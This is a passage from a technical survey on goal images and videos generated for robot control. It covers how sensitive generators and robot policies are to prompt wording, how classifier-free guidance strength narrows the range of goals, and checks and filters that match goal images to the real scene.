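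1X then ran each of three versions on the robot 30 times per task: one with neither detailed captions nor first-person human video, one with detailed captions alone, and one with both. All three did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, a familiar task. Only the version with both ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, and 1X reports that the others misinterpreted the instruction. 1X didn't test human video with brief captions, so the results can't show whether the detailed captions were necessary for the dish.

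In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt instead of the training. They gave video generators about 100 simulated robot tasks, once with the dataset's own instructions and once with more descriptive versions written by Gemini 3 Pro. They extracted movements from each video and had a simulated robot carry them out.

| Model | Success, standard instructions | Success, rewritten instructions |
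|---|---|---|
| SeedDance 2.0 | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| Kling 3.0 | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Wan 2.7 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| LTX 2.3 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Cosmos Policy, usual cameras | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Cosmos Policy, benchmark's main camera | 13.6% | 7.8% |

Rewriting the prompt helped the general video generators or made no difference, but it hurt Cosmos Policy, which NVIDIA trained specifically on robot data. Each model may do best with the style of text it learned from. But robot training alone doesn't explain the drop, because two versions of Wan 2.2 with extra training on robot recordings also improved, from 1.9% to 7.8% and from 2.9% to 5.9%. The effects are also small, since one percentage point is about one task.

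Rewriting the instructions left Kling's overall success rate unchanged, but its success rose from 16.7% to 21.4% on tasks with several objects and fell from 12.5% to zero on tasks with several stages.

Wording also affected the automatic judges. Zhao and colleagues had two vision-language models score each video made from the rewritten instructions twice, first with the standard instruction in the question and then with the rewritten one. For Wan 2.2's videos of the simplest tasks, Qwen3-VL-Plus's average score for physical plausibility rose from 2.4 to 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini's stayed at about 1.1. Anyone who uses a model to sort generated goals should therefore ask it the same question every time, whatever prompt produced the goal.

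### Rewording in image and video generators

Changing one or two characters in a prompt can change the picture completely. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) searched for the edits of this size that most disrupted the text encoder, the network that converts a prompt into numbers for the generator. With these edits, the image generator SDXL drew something entirely different for two of the first five captions in a standard collection. The edits were chosen to do damage, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary typos would have the same effect.

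*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested less targeted changes to the prompt and found only slight instability across several image generators. It measured this with CLIPScore, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIPScore can reasonably test whether the generator still draws what the caption describes, but it can miss a change in the goal. Layouts A and B both match "a table set for dinner", so a generator could go from 70/20/10 to 40/50/10 with almost no change in its score.

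In *VARI*, Zhu, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording in more detail for video. They wrote five versions of each of 1,400 benchmark prompts and used the same starting noise for all five, which removes one source of random variation. A second model checked every rewrite for changes in objects, counts, positions, roles and the order of events. People reviewed a sample of 100 groups of prompt versions and agreed that all the rewrites kept the original meaning in 97 of them.

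The generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 scored 47.2 out of 100 on average, and 44.5 when only the worst wording in each group counted. The best and worst wordings differed by 4.9 points on average, and by 11.7 on a second benchmark. In about 11% of groups, at least one wording passed a fixed threshold while another failed. This last figure is the most worrying for a robot, because the user's choice of words can decide whether the video shows the task correctly. But like CLIPScore, these scores measure how well a video fits the request, so they don't detect when a different wording switches the video from one correct outcome to another equally correct one.

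Zhu and colleagues also tested changes of meaning, using 200 pairs of prompts that differed in one count, position, role or order of events. They scored each video against its own prompt and against the other prompt in the pair. The average difference would be zero if changing the prompt had no effect on the video, but it was 11.4 points on a 100-point scale. The differences were smallest for the order of events (9.5) and counts (10.8). The generator therefore responded to these changes, but the average doesn't show how often it got them right. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, found that image generators struggled even when the prompt specified only a simple shape and its location.

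Further training can reduce both faults at once. Zhu and colleagues trained the generator to produce the same set of correct videos from all five wordings and to avoid videos that had failed a separate check. The share of groups with mixed success fell from 11.1% to 4.4%, while the difference for real changes of meaning rose from 11.4 to 13.9. The variety of videos from a single prompt fell by only about 4%.

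### Rewording in robot policies

Researchers have found that wording has much larger effects on policies that go directly from an instruction to actions, without generating a goal. Most of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that each have one fixed instruction. Researchers usually train and test the policies on that exact sentence.

In *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions given to seven robot policies, and success rates fell by 22 to 52 percentage points. Renaming the objects caused most of the drop. In 80–96% of the failures, the robot set off on the wrong course rather than carrying out the right one badly. Of the benchmark's 4,092 rewordings, 2,963 change the words for both the action and the object, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*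 (2026), policies with similar scores on the original instructions scored from 51% to 82% on these rewordings.

The kind of rewording matters. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared π0 and π0.5.

| Change to the instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Several words replaced | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| A distracting clause added | 55.8% | 93.2% |
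| Objects described by their use | 7.4% | 30.4% |

The last row includes instructions that call a wine bottle a sealed container for grape-based drinks, which few people would say to a robot. But ordinary synonyms can fail too. For one policy in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026), a new name for an object worked in 432 of 450 attempts when it shared a word with the name used in training, and in 1 of 50 when it didn't.

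The same policy also had the opposite fault. When the researchers replaced the destination in the instruction, the robot still completed the original task in 499 of 502 attempts. Another experiment in that paper suggests why. The researchers trained a policy on tasks that involved moving a bowl, and varied how often the destination in the instruction matched the movement in the demonstration. The robot put the bowl in the named place 16–19% of the time when the two never matched in training, and 72–76% of the time when they matched in a quarter of the demonstrations. A model learns to respond to a word when its training data make the word useful for predicting what happens next. A generator trained only on tables with the fork on the left would likewise be unlikely to learn to respond to "right".

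A policy that ignores its instruction can look robust to paraphrase. Li and colleagues gave policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, still completed the original task 96% of the time, so rewording the instruction could hardly make a difference. On another group, where only the instruction identified the task, it never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction, and paraphrasing the correct instruction lowered its score by 10.4 points.

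These numbers don't apply directly to goal generators. The LIBERO policies were fine-tuned on as few as ten sentences, while general image and video generators learn from enormous numbers of captions. The risk is greater for a generator fine-tuned on robot recordings with short, repetitive labels.

### Expanding the prompt automatically

Many generators come with a language model that rewrites short prompts as longer ones in the style of the training captions. Zhu and colleagues tested the official rewriter for HunyuanVideo-1.5 and scored the videos against the original request.

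| Measure | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Average score of each group's worst wording | 44.5 | 53.1 |
| Average gap between best and worst wording | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Groups with mixed success | 11.1% | 7.6% |

Expanding the prompts helped even the worst wordings, but the gap between wordings grew, probably because the rewriter expanded each one separately and added different details. Expansion makes the style of the prompts more uniform without necessarily making the goals more uniform.

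The details that a prompt rewriter adds are a bigger problem for a robot than for someone making a picture. "Set the table for dinner" might become "an oak table set for two, with white plates, silver cutlery and candles". This may produce a better picture, but it also fixes the number of diners, rules out chopsticks and adds a fire risk. DALL-E 3 expands prompts by default, so *MetaLogic* (2025) had to begin each prompt with an instruction not to add any detail in order to compare logically equivalent prompts.

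A safer approach is to add only what the system knows about the room, as DALL-E-Bot did by listing the objects on the table. The designer can also save and reuse the expanded prompt, so that the same request doesn't produce new details each time.

### Pooling over paraphrases

Another remedy is to generate goals from several wordings and pool them. Pooling the 70/20/10 and 40/50/10 results equally gives 55/35/10, which depends less on either wording. The pool has to contain whole pictures, not blends of their layouts.

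Pooling can't remove an error that all the wordings share. Li and colleagues explain this for robot actions. Let a* be the right action, and suppose that the action from wording k is a* + b_k + ε_k, where b_k is a consistent error caused by the wording and ε_k is independent random error that averages to zero. The expected squared error of the average of K actions is then

$$\Big\|\frac1K\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2+\frac1{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2.$$

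The second term shrinks as K grows. The first shrinks only if the errors from different wordings cancel.

In experiments with the original OpenVLA, the robot chose the action closest to all the others instead of averaging the actions, because the average of two good grasps from opposite sides could cause a collision.

| Instructions given to OpenVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| The training instruction | 85.6% |
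| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Three paraphrases, pooled | 53.2% |
| The training instruction and three paraphrases, pooled | 68.8% |
| One paraphrase, after further training on paraphrases | 83.6% |

Pooling three paraphrases raised success by 5.6 points, which could be chance, and left the robot 32 points below its success rate with the training instruction. Training on paraphrases removed nearly all of the loss. The same amount of extra training on the original instructions raised success with a paraphrase only to 50.8%, so the new wordings made the difference. The policy trained on paraphrases hadn't learned to ignore the instruction, since it still almost never completed the original task when given the wrong one.

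A generator trained on many captions may have smaller shared errors than this policy, so pooling may work better. But if every paraphrase contains "dinner" and most pictures of dinner show forks, the pooled goals will still mostly show forks.

### Showing the goal to the user

The user can supply information that rewording the prompt cannot. A system could show one example of each common layout and how often the generator drew it, then let the user choose. That choice sets the goal directly, even if the prompt's wording favored a different layout. If the system expands prompts, it can also show the longer text, so the user can easily spot and correct an added detail such as "for two".

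A single picture is less useful because it doesn't show what else the generator might have drawn. People can also approve a picture without noticing what is missing, such as two of the four places they need. They can't review every subgoal image in a system like π0.7, but they can check the written subtask those images depend on.

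## Setting guidance strength: how narrow the range of goals becomes

How often a generator draws each outcome depends on the prompt and on guidance strength, w. At w = 1, there is no extra push toward the prompt. Designers often set w much higher because the pictures then match the prompt better. The generator may then draw layout A in nearly every picture, even if it learned to draw it only 70% of the time.

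### One network, two predictions

The usual method comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022). Earlier systems steered a diffusion model with a separate classifier, which developers had to train on noisy images. Ho and Salimans instead trained one network to work both with and without a prompt. Their prompts were class labels, such as dog breeds, and they blanked the label in a random share of the training examples. Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, while blanking half gave worse results.

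At each denoising step, the sampler runs the network twice on the same noisy image x_t, once with the prompt c and once without it, and extrapolates from one prediction to the other:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\big].$$

With w = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and with w = 1 it uses the network's ordinary prediction for that prompt. Values above 1 go past that prediction, further away from the one made without the prompt. Some papers, including Ho and Salimans's, use 0 for the setting called w = 1 here, so their weights are 1 lower than w.

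### The distribution that guidance aims for

If p(x) is the distribution without a prompt, guidance is meant to approach

$$p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}.$$

The ratio in brackets is how often an outcome appears with the prompt, divided by how often it appears without it. Suppose the generator draws layouts A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time without a prompt, and 70%, 20% and 10% of the time with the prompt "a table set for dinner". The ratios are then 1.4, 0.67 and 0.5.

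| w | A | B | C | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.31 |
| 7.5 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.02 |

At w = 7.5, a robot that generated a new picture every evening would lay B about once every 14 months and C about once every 15 years. If C is the custom of a small group, guidance this strong almost removes that custom from the robot's goals.

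Layout A wins here because it has the highest ratio, not because it is the most common. To separate the two, suppose instead that plain tables make up 60% of the pictures with or without the prompt, while candlelit tables rise from 5% without it to 20% with it.

| Kind of table | No prompt | With the prompt, w = 1 | With the prompt, w = 3 | With the prompt, temperature ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 60% | 16% | 82% |
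| Candlelit | 5% | 20% | 83% | 9% |
| Other | 35% | 20% | 2% | 9% |

Guidance turns most goals into candlelit tables because candles are distinctive of dinner. The formula doesn't measure whether a candlelit table is more useful, safer or more welcome than a plain one.

The last column shows the effect of temperature, the corresponding setting for language models. A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favor the likelier tokens. If the model chooses among the three kinds of table with a single token, a temperature of ½ makes the plain table even more common. A low temperature favors the answers that are already most likely given the prompt, whereas guidance favors those that the prompt makes more likely than they would be without it.

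Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which can have a different effect from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose 60% of a model's descriptions begin with "cutlery" and then split evenly among six endings, while the other 40% begin with "chopsticks" and always end the same way. Sampling token by token at a temperature of ½ raises the cutlery share to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the seven complete descriptions would lower it to 27%, because each cutlery description has a probability of only 10%.

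### What the sampler draws instead

Diffusion guidance has a similar problem because it adjusts each denoising step separately. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proved that the two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, don't in general draw from p_w. DDPM adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM adds none after the start. They produce the same distribution without guidance but can produce different ones with it.

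Bradley and Nakkiran worked out exactly the case where the outcome is a single number, normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. At guidance strength w, the variance is 2/(w+1) for p_w, (2 − 2^{2−2w})/(2w−1) for DDPM and 2^{1−w} for DDIM.

| w | Variance of p_w | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
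| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

At w = 7.5, DDIM's variance is about a twentieth of what the formula gives. Real images are far more complicated, so these numbers won't apply to them, but they show that changing the sampler can narrow the range of goals even if w stays the same.

The underlying mistake is to assume that sharpening a distribution and then adding noise gives the same result as adding noise first. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequence with two classes of data that don't overlap. Every point in the requested class is equally certain to belong to it, so p_w is the same for every w above zero. Yet as w rises, the samples crowd toward the edge of the class furthest from the other one. If dinner tables always held 8 to 12 objects and other tables held fewer, a generator with this behavior would increasingly produce tables with close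 to 12, giving the robot more to lay than most dinners need.

Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why very strong guidance ruins images. In their example, the sample moves past the edge of the real data before coming back. The network may predict poorly there, and they prove that even a small error can stop the sample from returning if w is large enough.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which guidance amplifies features specific to the prompt and also pulls samples toward a central point. The samples can still include several distinct kinds of image, but images of the same kind become more alike. The analysis assumes that the network is poor at modeling images without a prompt, and the paper suggests that guidance may help less as the network gets better at this.

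### Too little and too much

Bradley and Nakkiran note that unguided images, even from large models, are often incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt. Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off by generating 50,000 images at each of many guidance strengths and computing two scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the generated images as a group with real ones, and lower is better. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can label each image confidently and the images cover many classes.

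| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 421 |

A little guidance brought the images closer to the real collection, probably by correcting some of the network's errors. By w = 2 the match was slightly worse than with no guidance, and it kept getting worse as w increased, while the Inception score kept rising. Someone who chose w only by how recognizable each picture was would therefore choose the highest value available. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colors, which could matter for a robot that identifies objects by color.

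Text-to-image models lose variety too as guidance gets stronger. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance strength of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5 lowered two measures of variety. The best setting also depends on what the picture shows. In *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), which makes average images of concepts, values from 1 to 5 distorted monstera leaves, while a value of 12 oversaturated the images. Zebras, which vary less, needed less guidance than monsteras.

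Strong guidance can also change what a request means. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a simple method that uses constant weights to combine the predictions for two conditions joined by "or". The generator often drew both conditions when an image could satisfy both. When it couldn't, the generator blended them, so "red or yellow" produced orange. A robot that can use either a fork or chopsticks might receive a goal image that shows both, or one that shows an object that is neither.

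### Keeping more of the range

One remedy is to guide only part of the sampling process. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) found that guidance hurts in the early, noisiest steps, helps in the middle and makes little difference at the end. Restricting it to the middle improved the best FID on a standard image collection from 1.81 to 1.40 and saved computation. Since the broad structure of a picture forms early, leaving the early steps unguided may also preserve more table layouts, but FID doesn't measure how the share of each layout changes.

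Autoguidance, from *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), replaces the prediction made without a prompt with one from a weaker version of the same model. The weaker version tends to make the same errors, only larger, so moving away from its prediction reduces the better model's errors. The paper tested this by damaging a good image model and guiding it with a more heavily damaged copy, which restored the original model's FID at w = 2.25. The damage was artificial, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how well autoguidance corrects an ordinary model's errors. Autoguidance also needs a suitable weaker model. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) removes that need by making the weak prediction with the main model while randomly switching off some of its connections.

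Other methods change the starting noise. The first denoising prediction already shows the rough layout and where objects go, so *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) adjusts the starting noise across a whole batch to make these early predictions differ. The method in *Initialization is Half the Battle* raised variety at every guidance strength tested. Both could show a user more options. But a deliberately spread-out batch is not a random sample, so counting its pictures won't recover the 70/20/10 split.

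Developers can also train a model to produce guided images without running two predictions at each step. If they train it for a single value of w, the narrowing becomes part of the model's weights and the user can't reduce it. *SCALE* (2026) also builds the effect into one model, but keeps two adjustable settings that add no computation during generation. One setting imitates stronger guidance, and it reduces variety just as ordinary guidance does.

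### Guidance weights in UniPi and SuSIE

UniPi uses classifier-free guidance to make its videos follow both the instruction and the photograph of the scene. It compares a prediction made with both to one made with neither, so a single weight strengthens the influence of both. Du and colleagues give the formula but not the weight they used, and they don't report results for different weights. We therefore can't tell from their success rates whether stronger guidance would have made the videos more accurate or only more alike.

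SuSIE, which edits the robot's camera view into a subgoal image, has separate weights for the photograph and the instruction. This follows the InstructPix2Pix editor it is built on, whose target can be written as

$$p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid I)}{p(x)}\right)^{w_I}\left(\frac{p(x\mid I,c)}{p(x\mid I)}\right)^{w_c},$$

where I is the camera image and c the instruction. Raising w_I keeps the subgoal closer to the real scene. Raising w_c favors changes that the instruction makes more likely than they would be from the photograph alone. Black and colleagues used 2.5 for the image and 7.5 for the text, to make sure the editor paid attention to both, and sampled with DDIM in 50 steps.

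Those weights probably produce a narrow range of subgoals. This may do little harm in SuSIE, where any workable grasp is enough. It would matter more to a household that wants varied table settings. The success rates were measured with only this pair of weights, so they don't show how much the guidance contributed.

### Guidance toward better actions

Guidance can favor good outcomes if "good" is the prompt. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply it to a policy that generates actions. Let b(a | s) be the policy that produced the training data, and let g be a label that marks an action as good. Their guided policy aims for

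$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\;\propto\; b(a\mid s)\left(\frac{b(a\mid s,g)}{b(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}.$$

This is the formula for pictures, with the label "good action" as the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that action a is labeled good in situation s. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the old policy's average in that situation. Frans and colleagues prove that if the probability of the label rises with the advantage, the new policy does at least as well as the old one for any w of zero or more. The proof assumes that the advantages are correct and that the sampler draws from π_w exactly. The label could also come from people's ratings, but the policy would then improve only by the raters' standards.

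In some experiments, Frans and colleagues labeled an action good whenever its estimated advantage was zero or more. The label's probability is then either 0 or 1, and raising it to a higher power changes nothing, so in theory w shouldn't matter. Changing w still improved performance. Chidambaram and colleagues' example of two classes that don't overlap suggests that the sampler may have pushed actions away from the bad ones, although the formula doesn't predict this.

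The experiments closest to generated goals used a goal-conditioned policy, with the goal as the prompt. At w = 1, the policy imitates the recorded actions that led to similar goals. Frans and colleagues compared w = 1 with w = 3 on 24 simulated tasks. At w = 3, success rose on 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four, although many of the differences were small. They also tried guidance in a two-level system in which one policy proposes subgoals and another pursues them.

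| Simulated task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a giant maze | 4% | 30% |
| Move one cube, using camera images | 13% | 37% |
| Move two cubes, using camera images | 10% | 7% |
| Walk a humanoid through a medium maze, with subgoals | 23% | 64% |
| Steer a point through a large maze, with subgoals | 75% | 57% |

The humanoid result is encouraging for generated subgoals, but the last row shows that the same setting can hurt an easier task. Performance generally improved as w increased, then broke down past a certain point. Because w is set during sampling, that point can be found by running a series of trials with one trained network. Methods that fix the strength during training need a new training run for each value. Frans and colleagues tested only in simulation, where failed trials have little consequence.

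Ai and colleagues at Physical Intelligence have used the same idea on real robots. They trained π0.7 on recordings of mixed quality, including failures, labeled with speed, quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. For tasks that need dexterity, they also apply guidance, comparing the actions predicted with these labels to those predicted without them. Their weights are one lower than w, so 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 correspond to w = 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2.

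A version of π0.7 without the labels did worse on laundry, espresso and box-building tests, especially in successful attempts per hour. This supports using the labels but doesn't isolate the benefit of pushing toward them with a higher w. The model that generates π0.7's subgoal images also uses guidance, for both text and images.

### Choosing a value

Designers can choose w by trying several values on the same scenes, with the same starting noise, and measuring adherence, variety and task success at each value. Adherence is the share of pictures that show the right object in the right final state. Variety is the entropy of the outcomes among those correct pictures, so that mistakes don't count as variety. Measuring task success requires having the agent carry out the goals, because a clearer picture isn't necessarily easier to reproduce. The comparison should cover several kinds of task,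 since the best value differs between subjects, and designers should repeat it after changing the sampler.

Chidambaram and colleagues suggest a rule that could narrow the search for a guidance strength, w. For data like that in their theory, they recommend the largest w at which samples don't swing away from the real data and back during generation. The rule is meant to produce good image quality, so this w is an upper limit for a designer who also needs variety.

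For a single dinner, the designer can choose the w with the highest task success and accept the loss of variety. If the robot should match the generator's distribution over many dinners, w should stay near 1, and discarding bad pictures may work better than using guidance to avoid them. Suppose 60% of unguided pictures are usable, compared with 90% at w = 3. Each guided step runs the network twice, so producing a usable picture takes as much computation as 2.2 unguided pictures at w = 3, but only 1.7 at w = 1. Discarding pictures preserves the 70/20/10 split only if the generator fails at the same rate on all three layouts, which the designer can check by measuring the failure rate for each.

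## Checking that the goal image matches the real scene

When a generator edits the robot's own camera view, comparing the result with the original photograph can help identify unusable pictures to discard. Apart from the robot's arm, the new picture should differ from the original only as the instruction requires. A picture can look natural and still fail this test. For example, if the instruction is to put the fork left of the plate but the picture shows the spoon there, the robot may move the spoon.

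### A check for each mismatch

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) compares image generators for robots and introduces automatic checks for 15 properties of a goal image. The table groups the main checks by the fault they catch.

| Mismatch | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong object moved | Ask a vision-language model which object changed, and whether it is the one in the instruction |
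| Right object, wrong result | Ask whether the object is at the named destination, or whether the drawer is now open |
| Other objects moved | Outline every object in the photograph, find each one in the new picture and measure how far it moved |
| Object removed | Look for outlines that have shrunk to almost nothing |
| Object duplicated | Count the copies and check that the old position is empty |
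| Object added | List everything in the photograph and look for anything new |
| Background drift | Compare overall brightness, and the color, texture and shape of each object |
| Wrong scale or viewpoint | Match points in the two images and calculate what camera movement would explain the difference |
| Wrong robot body | Count the robot arms and look for human hands |

The checks agreed with human judgments 91.7% of the time on 278 labeled examples. But the check for whether other objects moved sorts everything into a "moved" group and a "still" group, so it can label an object as moved even when nothing has moved.

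A changed viewpoint doesn't always make a picture useless. Chen, Chen and Chou (2026), in *VerifLM*, use the picture only to find where one object should be relative to another, such as a mug relative to the rack it will hang on. They then apply this to the rack's real position:

$$T_{\text{mug}}^{\text{goal}} = T_{\text{rack}}^{\text{real}}\;T_{\text{mug relative to rack}}^{\text{picture}}.$$

Each T is a position and an orientation. A shift of the whole scene affects the mug and the rack equally, so it cancels out.

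This doesn't help if the generator has stretched the rack, or if the software that estimates depth puts the mug too far away. VerifLM therefore tries many positions near the one in the picture in a physics simulator and rejects those in which the objects overlap or slip out of place. In 216 trials, 24 for each of nine tasks, the position taken directly from the picture was good in 84. After the simulator check, it was good in 160, and a real robot arm completed 155. The check helped little with putting a mug on a plate, where many positions work (good trials rose from 19 to 22 of 24), but with putting two plates in a narrow stand, good trials rose from 0 to 13.

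A picture may also show a human hand or another robot's gripper. Software can paint the right robot over it, but *Cloak* (2026) warns that the new robot may clash with the background or contain invented details. *Cloak* instead uses the known shape of the robot's hand to mask it out of the policy's images. Training can also reduce the harm from a mismatch. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that a robot could follow goal images containing human hands when its policy was trained on recordings of both people and robots. Designers should therefore test whether their policy tolerates an unfamiliar hand before they reject every picture that contains one.

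### Filtering subgoals in GHIL-Glue

*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) found that SuSIE and UniPi sometimes generated pictures that fitted the scene but not the instruction, even with strong guidance. When the robot followed one of these pictures, it started on a different task, which made later pictures more likely not to match the instruction either.

Hatch and colleagues' filter generates four to eight candidates and keeps the best one. A classifier takes the current view, a candidate and the instruction, and estimates the probability that going from the view to the candidate would make progress on the instruction. It learns from pairs of frames in successful recordings. As examples of failure, they gave it pairs with the wrong instruction, pairs with an unrelated second frame, and pairs in reverse order. The reversed pairs teach it to distinguish putting a pepper in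 a bowl from taking it out.

In one case, the robot was told to put a piece of sushi in a bowl, and seven of the eight candidate images showed it going into a drawer. The classifier correctly ranked the remaining image first. In another, the robot was told to put a banana in the drawer, and the classifier ranked an image of it going into the bowl first, perhaps because objects often go into bowls in the training data. The robot recovered because the next set of images, generated from its new view, showed the drawer.

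Hatch and colleagues also made the policy and the classifier less sensitive to small visual errors. During training, they cropped and recolored the current view and the goal image separately, so that the two no longer matched exactly. The table shows the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, in the CALVIN simulator.

| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
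| Filter only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Separate image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

Filtering the generated images made almost no difference to SuSIE until its policy could cope with their visual errors. UniPi gained more from the filter, probably because its inverse dynamics model compares two generated frames, which tend to have the same flaws. On a real robot, the filter and the more tolerant policy together raised SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 in 120 attempts. The filter doesn't test whether the policy can reach the chosen subgoal, and Hatch and colleagues suggest adding such a test in future work.

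### Predicting where things go before drawing them

Chatterjee and colleagues tried to prevent mismatches instead of filtering them out. Their method, SGE-Goal, makes a goal image in three steps.

1. Existing detection models find the objects named in the instruction and outline them in the photograph.
2. A fine-tuned image model draws a second outline, showing where those objects will be afterward.
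3. Another fine-tuned model draws the finished scene from the photograph, the instruction and both outlines.

Training for the third step penalizes changes outside the two outlines:

$$L_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big\|(\hat I - I)\odot(1-M)\big\|^2.$$

Here, I is the photograph, Î is the generated picture, N is the number of values in the image, and M is 1 inside either outline and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by 1 − M leaves only the parts of the scene that should stay the same.

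A person or a program can also inspect the outlines before the final picture exists. In one failure, the first step outlined a yellow pepper instead of a yellow duck hidden in a box. In another, the second step put a fork on a pot instead of to its left. The third step can fail even with correct outlines, as when it drew a new magenta block where a blue one had been. Because the outlines are flat, they describe a swinging door only approximately.

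### Which pictures helped the robot

Chatterjee and colleagues compared nine generators on CALVIN, keeping the robot policies frozen and changing only the source of the goal images. The table gives success rates for one to five tasks in a row with GR-MG, a policy that receives both a goal image and the written instruction. FLUX.1 Kontext is the openly available image editor used in the better version of SGE-Goal.

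| Source of the goal image | 1 task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True image of the result | 73.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| SGE-Goal (FLUX.1 Kontext) | 73.1% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 36.9% | 18.1% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 36.7% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| SuSIE's editor | 55.8% | 28.4% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
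| FLUX.1 Kontext, no fine-tuning | 50.3% | 28.6% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| No image, instruction only | 59.0% | 37.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

On one task, SGE-Goal's images were almost as useful as true ones. In the last row, images from SuSIE's editor and the untuned FLUX.1 Kontext were worse than no image on one task. With a second frozen policy, taken from GHIL-Glue, SGE-Goal again led the generators on one task, with 29.2% to Gemini's 13.2%, while true images reached 39.0%.

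Chatterjee and colleagues then used rank correlation to test which of their 15 properties predicted success. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Adherence, meaning the right object in the right final state, had correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 with success under the two policies. The correlation for photorealism had a strength of only 0.25 under one policy and 0.07 under the other. Qwen Image Edit had the highest share of photorealistic pictures, 71%, but finished well behind SGE-Goal, with 43%.

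### How far the conclusion holds

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that designers should choose a generator by how well the robot performs with it, not by its rank on an image-editing leaderboard. The advice is sound, but their comparison with commercial editors is uneven because SGE-Goal was trained on about 22,000 examples from CALVIN, while Gemini and GPT Image were not fine-tuned on them.

The outlines helped SGE-Goal outperform its base model, FLUX.1 Kontext. Fine-tuned without them, the base model reached 50.7% on one task, almost the same as with no fine-tuning, so extra data alone doesn't explain the lead. Adding the first outline raised this to 60.1%, and adding the second raised it to 73.1%. Gemini might also have improved with similar training, so the results don't show that a small editor is inherently better for robots.

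Adherence doesn't fully explain the results either. In the automatic checks, SGE-Goal's pictures changed the right object 36% of the time and showed the right final state 46% of the time. Gemini's figures were 35% and 46%, yet its success rate on five tasks was one-seventh of SGE-Goal's. A rank correlation uses only the order of the generators, so it can be high even when the top ones are nearly tied. Something else must account for most of the gap, possibly unwanted color changes. Their correlation with success on CALVIN was between 0.65 and 0.87 in strength, although the study doesn't give its direction.

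Nine generators is also a small sample, and four of them were versions of the same two base editors. The link with adherence on single tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the generators' labels almost never produced one as strong. But the weak result for photorealism may depend on the policies. The GHIL-Glue policy and a third policy, which the researchers trained themselves, had both been trained to tolerate differences in color and contrast. Visual errors clearly hurt SuSIE's original policy, which had no such training.

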